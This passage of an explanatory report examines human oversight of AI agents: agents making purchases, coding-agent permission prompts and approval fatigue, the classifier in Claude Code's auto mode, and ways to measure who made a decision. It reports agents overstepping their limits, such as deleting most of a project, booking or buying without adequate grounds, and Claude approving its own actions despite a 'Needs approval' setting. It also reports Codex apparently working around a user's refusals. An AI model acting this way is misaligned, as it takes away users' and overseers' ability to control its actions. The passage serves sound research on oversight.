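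These results make it harder to say where the judgment takes place. If the agent picks a stapler because it has better reviews, the weighing took place in the model. If it would have picked whichever of three staplers appeared in the top row, the layout determined the choice, and perhaps nobody weighed anything. The agent's written reasons won't reliably reveal the difference, since it can describe the chosen stapler's merits in either case.

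### When a known preference permits a purchase

Even when an agent's selection matches what the user likes, the agent might not have permission to buy it without asking. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked fifteen people to imagine being shoppers who had delegated a purchase. For each case, the participants chose the most that the agent could do alone: not buy, ask first, or buy automatically. The study used 270 cases covering fashion and hotels.

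In the basic case, the item suited the shopper's taste, the product information answered her main concern, the price was normal, and she could return it. The researchers then changed one or two of these conditions at a time. They also added signs of scarcity, such as a warning that stock was low.

Even in the basic case, knowing that the shopper would like the item wasn't enough to permit an automatic purchase in most answers. Of the 63 answers, 26 allowed the agent to buy, 33 were for asking first and 4 were against buying.

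Sixteen models faced the same kinds of cases under five standing instructions, ranging from "buy only if certain" to "just buy the best match". They held back from 81 percent of non-refundable hotel bookings under the most cautious instruction and 10 percent under the most permissive. Price limits worked much better. The models bought items that exceeded the shopper's stated limit in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The manager's booking fits this pattern, because she had set a limit of 200 euros but said nothing about refunds.

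The models also often bought items after marking the evidence as inadequate. This was true of 60 percent of the purchases they made when product information was missing or contradictory. They bought 89 percent of the items described as a poor match for the shopper's taste, while the people allowed an automatic purchase in only 29 percent of their answers about such items.

One remedy Shimizu and colleagues tried was a separate model that checked whether the product information addressed the shopper's concern. It stopped every purchase made on weak evidence and, under the most permissive instruction, needed about a quarter as many confirmations as asking every time. But this check covers only the evidence, and the people disagreed about much else, especially price and taste. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's own answers predicted that person's other answers fairly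 well, with a median score of 0.79. A model trained on everyone else's answers did worse.

A model trained on one kind of purchase did poorly on the other. For the one person who judged all 270 cases, a model trained only on fashion or only on hotels scored between 0.83 and 0.91 on the same kind of purchase, but only about 0.3 on the other. The shoes a manager would let an agent buy are therefore a poor guide to which hotels she would let it book.

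The fifteen participants imagined making purchases rather than spending their own money. They came from the researchers' own network, including one member of the research team and another person who joined it later. They often disagreed, but nobody asked them to judge the same cases twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individuals judging inconsistently. The models' instructions also pushed them towards buying, and the researchers caution against reading the rates as real-world rates. The broad result is still persuasive, because the people and the models saw the same information and many models bought where most people would have wanted the agent to ask a question.

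### Users who want the agent to choose

Many people use an agent because they don't want to choose. For them, the agent's selection is the service they asked for, and it seems odd to call it a loss of control. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74 percent would delegate routine shopping tasks. One participant in the Morae comparison was comfortable letting an agent proceed on its own but thought others might want more pauses.

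This objection holds for many ordinary choices. Few people have a view on staplers, and an agent that asks about them wastes their time. But in the same survey, only about one person in ten would let an agent complete a purchase. Many people apparently want the agent to search and narrow the options while they keep the last step, but a confirmation can settle less under that arrangement than under any other. We also can't tell from their wish to delegate which choices they meant to hand over.

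Delegation can be chosen or unnoticed. In chosen delegation, the user knows that a choice is open and lets the agent make it. In unnoticed delegation, the agent or its software settles a choice that the user didn't know existed. The manager knowingly left the comparison of hotels to the agent but didn't know there was a choice of refund terms, and confirmed both the hotel and the terms with the same click.

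Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping, where a boss approves because she knows too little to do anything better, from choosing not to overrule subordinates. A boss who knows enough to overrule them may still decide not to in small matters, to build a reputation for not interfering so that they take more initiative. Unnoticed delegation goes further than rubber-stamping, since the user doesn't even know there is something to find out.

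Chosen delegation can cover choices the user didn't foresee, because she can approve a rule instead of each choice, as in *Toward a Science of Intent*. A manager who tells the agent to settle anything that would cost less than 20 euros to undo has accepted choices she can't list, but she knows the most that each one could cost her. "Book whatever you think is best" is harder to interpret. The words could include a non-refundable rate, but she may have been thinking only about which hotel to book. If she would be astonished to learn that the agent had committed her to pay for a room she might not use, the broad wording is weak evidence that she meant to delegate that choice.

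The Morae field study gives a reason not to infer consent from silence. Participants didn't object to the agent's picks, but in nearly all the cases they discussed, they hadn't known there was a choice to make. Some of them might not have cared about the flavour of the water, but the agent had no way to identify them, and neither would an investigator who saw only the order.

Even when a user chooses to delegate, the delegation can go wrong if she misunderstands what she is delegating to. Someone who asks an agent for a good mouse pad expects it to compare them, but may get one it picked because of its position on the page. She agreed to rely on the agent's judgment, but the agent used little judgment in making that choice. Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or independent testers publish profiles of how each model responds to position, price and labels. These would give her a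 better idea of what she was leaving to the agent.

How much a user needs to know in advance also depends on whether she can undo the result. Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement in which the agent goes ahead without approval and the principal can step in later, at a cost. A flexible hotel rate gives the manager this option. She can let the agent book, look at the map that evening, and cancel if the route crosses a motorway. If the agent has paid 161 euros a night for a non-refundable room, she can't get the money back, whatever she finds on the map. She can control that choice only before the booking, and only if she knows there are two rates.

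## What people do at permission prompts

Many things a coding agent does are hard to undo, such as deleting a file with no backup. Coding agents therefore use permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a single action before it runs. The action is often a shell command, a typed instruction that can read, change or delete almost anything on the user's computer. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. They point out that a single request to reorganize a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts.

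### What a prompt shows

A prompt usually shows the command and asks for a yes or no. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from Codex, whose user had asked it to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched the file for the result, but it didn't show the effect, which was one changed word. A programmer could work that out from the code, but it takes longer than pressing Enter.

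Other commands are short and reveal even less. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, so the user would have to open that file to know what she is approving. Comparing the command with her own request may not help either. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a test in which the user told the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The agent did so, but the tool also overwrote a source file. In another test, a database update the user had requested also deleted three tables. An automatic check allowed both commands, and a careful person might well have allowed them too.

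Many prompts also include an option to stop asking. The one from Codex included "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", a command that edits a file in place. The user has seen one edit to one file, but the option also covers later edits to files she hasn't seen. If the manager had clicked "always allow" when the hotel agent first wanted to use its booking tool for a refundable room, she would also have permitted it to book any non-refundable room.

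Such standing permissions are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written at least one rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules permit any Python program, which is close to permitting everything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. 62 percent of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts.

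Wang and colleagues observe that these permissions only widen, because the products have no principled way to narrow them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found an example when they tried five commercial agents. After giving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, they could not revoke it, and an old session still had access when they reopened it. One approval can therefore authorize hundreds of later actions that the user never considered.

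To see what happens when approval fails, Zhong and colleagues also analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing their file access. Confirmed harm appears in 158 of them, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or discovered weaknesses. They count the user's review among the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the action went through on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show the user what the command would do, with a few reports involving both. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

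Like the Reddit complaints, these reports don't give a failure rate, and they can't show how often prompts prevent damage. Zhong and colleagues distinguish three contributing factors, and the user's part was the smallest. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and gaps in the software around the model to 218.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Measuring how well people review permission prompts requires knowing which prompts are dangerous. For a study it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for coding sessions in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did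 no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused the command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. Anthropic also put the same commands through Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier takes the user's place. (A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, here "allow" and "block".) It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

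| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier stopped alone, and 110 would still have gone through.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time. Those who met it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5 percent of the time, while the classifier's rate didn't change with session length. Each tester saw only one such command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue is still the more natural explanation, as people also pay less attention to other warnings they see repeatedly.

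With one command per tester, we also can't tell how vigilance varied among them. A catch rate of 13.6 percent could mean that one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that all of them read about one prompt in seven. Choosing reviewers carefully would help an employer in the first case but not in the second.

The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects. But people often take more care when they know that someone is evaluating them, and real dangers can be much subtler than these commands. Anthropic was also assessing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping. The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large for sampling error to explain, but there is little reason to expect the same two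 figures in another workplace or with another agent.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade how much harm each contained. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. Using real projects answers part of the objection about artificiality. But Anthropic did not randomly assign users to modes, and both figures cover only flagged sessions, so differences in users and tasks may explain some of the gap.

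### Why a high approval rate proves little

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate is weak evidence for it, because most prompts are for harmless actions that a careful reviewer should also approve.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only those 10 and approves 99.9 percent of the prompts. A reviewer with the testers' catch rate of 13.6 percent lets about 9 of the 10 through and, if she refuses nothing else, approves 99.99 percent. Anyone who saw only the approval rates would think the two reviewers were almost equally good.

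More generally, the approval rate is

1 − p × c − (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of prompts that are dangerous, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of harmless prompts that the reviewer refuses. If p is 0.001, raising the catch rate from 0 to 1 lowers the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Almost everything depends on f, meaning how often people refuse harmless actions because they want something done differently. An approval rate of 97 percent means 300 refusals in 10,000 prompts. With 10 dangerous prompts, at least 290 of those refusals had some other reason, and the total could be 300 whether the users caught all 10 or none.

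Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, so they don't accept everything automatically, and they seem more willing to reject a plan than a single command. But a plan is also easier to disagree with, because it contains many choices and comes before the agent has done much of the work, and users can reject one just to ask for a revision. The rejection rate also doesn't measure whether users rejected the right plans. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most participants who couldn't edit the flawed plans trusted them.

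### What developers say they do

Two surveys that appeared in autumn 2026 asked developers about their own habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 percent reported reading permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimming them, and 20.6 percent approving by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests.

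Far more people say they read carefully than caught the dangerous command in Anthropic's test. These are different groups, so the gap can't measure how much developers overrate themselves. A person can also read a command carefully and fail to see what it would do. Among respondents, 76.6 percent look more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. This is sensible, but it depends on the prompt making clear that the request involves one of these actions, and "python3 setup.py" doesn't make that clear.

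Refusing a request may also restrict the agent less than the user expects. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging a program. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, apparently by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user who refuses to let an agent open a password file may want to protect only that file, or may not want the agent to use her passwords at all.

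Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and asked separately how they review an agent's code and how they approve its actions. An action can expose a password or delete data without leaving any trace in the finished code, so a good code review may miss it. Of the developers surveyed, 64 percent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, which was not a significant difference.

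Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not heard of any. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness may not explain the difference, because developers who give agents more to do may both hear about more problems and face more prompts. The survey did not measure how many prompts anyone saw.

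Both surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. That justification is less convincing for the 21 percent who often approved an agent's requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without close review. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve such requests or destructive commands without a close look. Being used to checking something concrete may lead people to review more closely, although the survey can't rule out that careful people both inspect diffs and review requests closely.

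### Interrupting instead of approving

People can supervise an agent without approving its actions one by one. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions.

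Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that requiring a human to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether people are in a position to intervene.

A person who follows what an agent is trying to do can notice that it has misunderstood the task, which individual prompts may not reveal. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But more interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. In the February data, 17 percent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and another 7 percent because the user already had enough help. Anthropic acknowledges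 that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who have switched off the prompts can no longer refuse an action, so interrupting is their main way to stop one.

A user's veto works only if she is watching and has time to use it. She can interrupt an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but an agent can delete a folder in less than a second. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65 percent said they intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command, though such commands may also be rarer. Human involvement also seems to be lower on harder work. In data from companies that build their own agents on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones.

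Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that users will remain able to supervise in either way. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". As a system does more by itself, its operator gets less practice and is least prepared in the rare cases where the system needs help. They argue that AI agents have this effect on their users. A stream of prompts tires people, and someone who only approves loses track of what the agent is doing. Over time, people who hand over their work lose the skill needed to judge it, and beginners may never acquire that skill.

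They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success when they train later models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training would favour agents whose proposals are confident and easy to skim, and those proposals would be even harder to review properly.

On this view, experienced users may be approving automatically because they have stopped supervising, even if they believe they still are. The evidence for short-term fatigue is fairly good, since the testers' catch rate was much lower late in a session than early on. But that drop concerns attention, which a night's sleep might restore. For a lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on developers' own accounts and on research into other kinds of automation and other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a language model. A direct test would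 follow the same users of coding agents for a year or more and measure whether they become worse at recognizing bad commands.

*Who Decides When Humans Authorize and AI Agents Execute* considers the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Its first reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorize during a long task. Its second is that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The first reply is persuasive, but it is as much an argument against relying on prompts as against automatic approval.

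The February figures fit both accounts. An interruption rate, like an approval rate, doesn't measure how many problems users missed. Nine interruptions in a hundred turns would be excellent supervision if ten turns had needed one, but poor if forty had.

### Who decides when a classifier replaces the prompt

Many users of Claude Code now see few prompts. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

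Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, while a classifier checks most other actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. A quick first stage allows whatever looks safe and passes the rest to a second stage, which reasons before deciding. If the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed, though it may also ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval.

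Several parties therefore share what used to be the user's decision:

| Choice | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| Which kinds of action are too dangerous by default | Anthropic, in more than twenty standard rules |
| Exceptions, extra rules and trusted locations | The user or her employer, if they change the settings |
| Whether a particular action breaks a rule | The classifier |
| Whether the user's words authorized the action | The classifier |
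| What to try after a block | Usually the agent |

Somebody weighed the reasons for the standard rules long before the action came up. But the classifier has to make a new judgment about what a user meant when it decides whether her words authorized a particular action.

The classifier makes many of its mistakes when judging whether the user authorized an action. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted, and the classifier allowed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who tells an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. In November 2026, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* found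 that the built-in checkers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code still misjudged whether users had authorized an action.

The classifier also blocks some harmless actions, 0.4 percent of them in Anthropic's earlier test on its employees' ordinary work. In the example of 10,000 prompts, it would block about 40 harmless actions and about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent can try something else.

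How much a user loses when the classifier takes over depends on how carefully she would have reviewed the prompts. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Someone who would have caught one dangerous command in seven loses much less. A user who knows what auto mode does and leaves it on has chosen to delegate. But Anthropic chose the default, so a user who never opens the settings may delegate without noticing.

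Users who choose to approve an agent's actions themselves may not get the chance. When Michael and Roesner tried the Claude chatbot in mid-2026 with its "Needs approval" setting on, Claude sometimes approved its own actions without telling them, and once created an email draft this way. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. An investigator who checked only the setting would wrongly conclude that the user had approved the action.

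## How to measure who made a decision

Even a genuine approval doesn't show how much the approver contributed. The simplest test is whether the process could have produced a result without that person. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux use this test to distinguish a gate from a veto. A person who acts as a gate is "in the loop", because the process can't produce a decision without them. A person with a veto is only "on the loop", because the process produces decisions unless they step in.

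On the automation scale, this line falls between level 5, where the human has to approve, and level 6, where the computer goes ahead unless the human objects within a limited time. If the manager in the hotel case doesn't respond, the agent books nothing at level 5 and books the hotel it chose at level 6.

The same person can be a gate for one decision and hold a veto over another. Baum and Laux give the example of a car whose driver has to confirm each lane change but can only override the route. The manager is a gate for the booking, but she is neither a gate nor a veto holder for the one-kilometre limit, because the agent applied it without asking or telling her.

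Being a gate doesn't require any judgment. If a colleague took over the manager's computer and pressed Confirm without looking at the screen, the colleague would be as much a gate as she was, because the booking still couldn't go through without the click. The payment system is also necessary, but nobody would say it chose the hotel.

Biologists face a similar difficulty, since an organism needs many things to develop. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) discusses how they separate causes that instruct a process from causes that merely permit it. The presence of one protein can trigger an entire body part to form, but the protein is only a switch. Simply saying yes to a proposal works much like that switch. The manager's price limit is closer to an instructive cause, because a different limit could have led to a different hotel.

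### Counting decisions in a transcript

Researchers can also count the decisions in a session and identify who made each one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) does this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the meaningful decisions in each session. It sorted them into planning decisions, such as which approach to take or when the work is finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to edit and which commands to use. It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, it attributed about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions to users.

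Anthropic sums this up by saying that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That fairly describes the averages, but Claude still made about 30 percent of the decisions about what to do. Every decision also counts equally in the percentages, so a user could make seven of ten planning decisions while Claude made the most important one.

The number of actions an agent takes is a poor measure of who made the decisions. Claude took more actions per prompt when it made most of the planning decisions (about 16) than when the user made most of the execution decisions (about 8). But it also took more actions per prompt for users with expert knowledge of the task (about 12) than for novices (about 5). A long run of actions can therefore mean that the user handed over the planning or gave very good directions.

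Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, count requirements instead. A requirement is a condition on the result that someone could check with a yes or no, such as an itinerary including a rest stop after lunch. Their tool, CoTrace, uses language models to split a conversation into small actions and label each as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither. It then scores how strongly each action influenced each requirement, giving 4 or 5 for a direct influence and 1 to 3 for an indirect one. A party's share of the shaping comes from adding up these scores:

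shaping by party *p* of requirement *r* = sum of influence(*a* → *r*) over all shaping actions *a* by *p*

Researchers applied CoTrace to 638 logs of people using chatbots for programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models accounted for 11 to 26 percent of the goal-shaping, depending on the task, and for nearly all of the execution. Their share of the goal-shaping was smallest for overall goals and grew as the goals became more specific. In data analysis, the models eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. Many of the models' requirements concerned details that users rarely mention, such as technical constraints and correctness checks.

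### Who gets credit for a pick from a menu

Suppose the agent had shown the manager its final three hotels and she had picked one. CoTrace would treat her pick as a requirement she created under the agent's indirect influence, a pattern Kim and colleagues label "Present Options → Select". Creating a requirement scores 5, and the agent's list would score between 1 and 3. If these were the only actions and both counted as shaping, she would get between 5/8 and 5/6 of the credit, or 63 to 83 percent. The split would be the same whether the agent had chosen the three from four hotels or from 240.

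Anthropic's classifier attributes each decision to one party, so it would have to credit her pick entirely to her or entirely to the agent. It could also list the agent's selection of the three hotels as a separate decision. The treatment of such menus matters a good deal for the 70 percent figure, because in Anthropic's earlier data, Claude Code's most common reason for stopping was to offer users a choice between approaches. If those picks count as users' planning decisions, part of the 70 percent attributed to users consists of choices among options that Claude selected.

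Users don't always agree with the credit they get. In a study by Kim and colleagues, CoTrace gave no credit for execution to a participant who had used the AI's suggestions as a template and chosen from them. The participant objected that "it doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items". Another thought that CoTrace gave the AI too much credit for merely suggesting views from a summit or a rooftop. A fixed score for making a list can't satisfy both participants, because compiling a list can take a lot of judgment or none.

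### How far to trust the counts

One of CoTrace's developers checked more than 100 items at each step and found that 96.6 percent of the goals, 92.2 percent of the requirements and 95.1 percent of the influence labels were correct. The check covered only what CoTrace extracted, so it doesn't show how many requirements the tool missed. Six of the nine wrong influence labels named the wrong party. In some of these, the user had stated a broad goal and the model had worked out the concrete requirement, but the judge mainly credited the user. The same error in the hotel case would credit the manager with the one-kilometre limit because she had said "near".

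The results also depend on which model does the judging. GPT-5.2, the main judge, traced 37 percent of requirements to the AI assistant. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, found about 2.7 times as many requirements and traced 77 percent of them to the assistant. Larger models agreed more closely. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet worked from GPT-5.2's list of requirements, the two models ranked conversations similarly by how much the user had shaped them (a correlation of 0.84).

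As a further check, Kim and colleagues added random errors to the judge's output. Their main findings usually held even at an error rate of 30 percent. But random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a consistent bias in the judge towards one party would shift every result in the same direction.

Anthropic had less to check its classifiers against, because Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard. It reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions and matched automatic records in the expected ways. For example, more than 90 percent of sessions labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. That is good evidence about the kind of work in a session, but a record of changed files doesn't show who decided to change them.

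CoTrace also produced a surprising comparison between chat systems and agents. These are the shares of requirements that each kind of system introduced:

| Task | Chat systems | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33.1% | 5.3% |
| Data analysis | 47.0% | 5.6% |
| Planning | 37.7% | 18.4% |

CoTrace counts a requirement only if someone states it in the conversation, and its instructions exclude implementation methods and one-off decisions. An agent that silently drops every hotel more than a kilometre away therefore adds no requirement by this measure. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals, even though they act more autonomously, but an agent can also appear to shape the task less because it settles more choices without mentioning them.

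The two columns also come from different datasets with different models, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison with simulated users. When agents could act without sending a message first, they introduced 24.5 percent of the requirements. When they had to send a message before each action, their share rose to 42.9 percent. Having to write a message may have led the agents to propose more, or it may have revealed choices they would have made anyway. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under both, the share depends heavily on how much the agent must say.

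The assistant's share of requirements also depends on the user. In other simulations, it rose from 31 to 70 percent when the simulated user could give vague directions. These percentages therefore describe one model working with one user, and a more careful user could get quite different figures from the same model.

People who accept the same evidence may still draw different conclusions from it. Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used CoTrace to review how students had used AI on an assignment. They found broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave a student's work a score of 0 and the other left it at 100.

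### What people say about their own part

Another way to find out who decided is to listen to the people involved. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, studied graduate students who built 73 websites, each for a different business, by "vibe coding", or describing what they wanted and letting an AI tool write the code. Nine of the students recorded a session and talked aloud as they worked.

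The recordings support opposite answers, depending on the measure. In phrases with verbs of creation, the student was the subject 131 times and the AI 69 times, which gives students a 66 percent share. When a model classified whom the students credited with making things, the AI led 130 to 66. The students' share was 34 percent by this measure, and it fell further as the sessions went on. The students described the work as something they were doing but gave the AI most of the credit for the results.

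The gap is large, but the evidence is preliminary. It covers nine sessions, a model did the first labelling, and the human checks were still in progress. It suggests that people can answer questions such as "Who made this?" differently depending on whether they are thinking of the effort or the result.

In a survey, 57 of the students rated who had led the work on a scale where 100 meant entirely the student, and the average was 67. The ratings barely correlated (0.06) with how much a student's site differed from the others, although the assignment rewarded original design. The students may still be right that they led, because someone can deliberately choose a common design. But they couldn't see everyone else's sites, so they had little chance to notice that their own resembled the tool's usual output.

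The recordings also show that transcripts can omit some of what students wanted. Shortly before eight of their prompts, students voiced 38 wishes aloud but typed only 27 of them. One omitted wish was that the site use no AI-generated images, so anyone who read only the prompt would assume the student had no view on the matter.

People may also revise their account of who decided what after seeing an analysis of their own conversation. Ten participants planned trips with an AI and then viewed CoTrace's analysis. Their average rating of their own contribution to the execution fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. One participant agreed with the outcome but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the scores may have influenced some of the revised ratings.

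### Changing one part of the process

To find out whether one part of a process affected the outcome, an investigator can change that part, run the process again and see whether the outcome changes. Transcripts and people's accounts don't show this because they describe only what happened.

Changing the human's reasons tests whether the process responds to what they care about. For example, a tester could give the agent the manager's request twice, adding in one version that her conference may move by a week. If the agent books a flexible rate in that version and the cheapest, non-refundable rate in the other, its choice of terms responds to her reasons. If it books the non-refundable rate both times, its choice doesn't respond to them, even if she confirms both bookings.

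This test closely matches a condition in a well-known philosophical account of control, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). The paper starts from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control but few could say what that meant. It argues that a person can be present and contribute causally without having meaningful control. For example, someone who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on may have too little information, or too few options, to influence what matters.

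Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the "tracing" condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as the degree to which a system's behaviour can vary with its controllers' reasons, intentions and goals.

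How often a system asks for approval doesn't determine how well it tracks human reasons. An agent that never asks could still follow the manager's reasons closely, and one that asks ten times could ignore them and rely on her to approve anyway. Tracking also doesn't require obeying the user in everything. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives the example of a passenger who doesn't mind if a self-driving car ignores a stop sign that drivers often overlook. The car should still obey traffic law, so designers have to decide whose reasons it should track and what it should do when they conflict.

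Kozlovski also identifies a limit in cases where the relevant reasons don't favour a single option. If the last three hotels are equally good overall, the agent can respond correctly to everything the manager cares about and still have to pick one. Changing her reasons won't reveal what settled that pick, but changing the order of the listings might, since the ACES experiment found that position alone can change what an agent buys.

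The student websites offer a rough, unplanned version of the test, because each student had a different business to present. Boussioux and colleagues grouped most of the sites into six visual styles. Knowing a business's sector removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty about its site's style. The designs therefore depended partly on the brief, but much of the variation had other sources. One may have been the students' own taste, which is also a human reason, so this is weak evidence that the tool made the choice.

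An investigator can test what a reviewer's approval adds by replacing the reviewer with a program that always approves. Removing the approval step wouldn't work, because the process would stop without it. If a manager would have approved 97 of 100 proposals, the program changes three outcomes. Anthropic's testers refused about one in seven of the planted dangerous commands, and the program would have let those through too.

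This test measures how often a reviewer changes the outcome, so it can underrate a careful reviewer who rarely needs to change it because the proposals are good. If the manager reads all 32 listings and concludes that the agent picked the best one, the booking is the same as if she had approved it automatically.

Replacing the model while keeping the request and the listings the same shows whether the choice depended on the model. If one model books the hotel by the park and another books the hotel by the station, the manager's request didn't settle which she would get. If both book the same hotel, her request may have left only one sensible option, or the models may share a habit, such as taking the first listing. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, warns that models from different companies can have the same blind spots because their makers trained them on overlapping public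 data.

Planting errors gives a direct measure of the catch rate, but a reviewer may be better at catching planted errors than the agent's own. Ghanem proposes a ratio to detect this:

ρ = reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors ÷ reviewer's miss rate on independently planted errors

Suppose the agent makes an error in 10 percent of its proposals and the reviewer misses 20 percent of planted errors. If she missed the agent's own errors at the same rate, 2 percent of all proposals would get through with an error. If 6 percent do, she is missing 60 percent of the agent's own errors, and ρ is 3. An audit that used only planted errors would greatly overstate how much protection she provides.

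A high ratio is likely when the agent's errors look convincing to the reviewer. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. An investigator can test for this by having some reviewers answer before they see the agent's answer, as with the radiologists who read comparable scans with and without an alert. Baum and Laux similarly distinguish people who could have reached the same judgment independently from people whose judgment depends on what the machine shows them.

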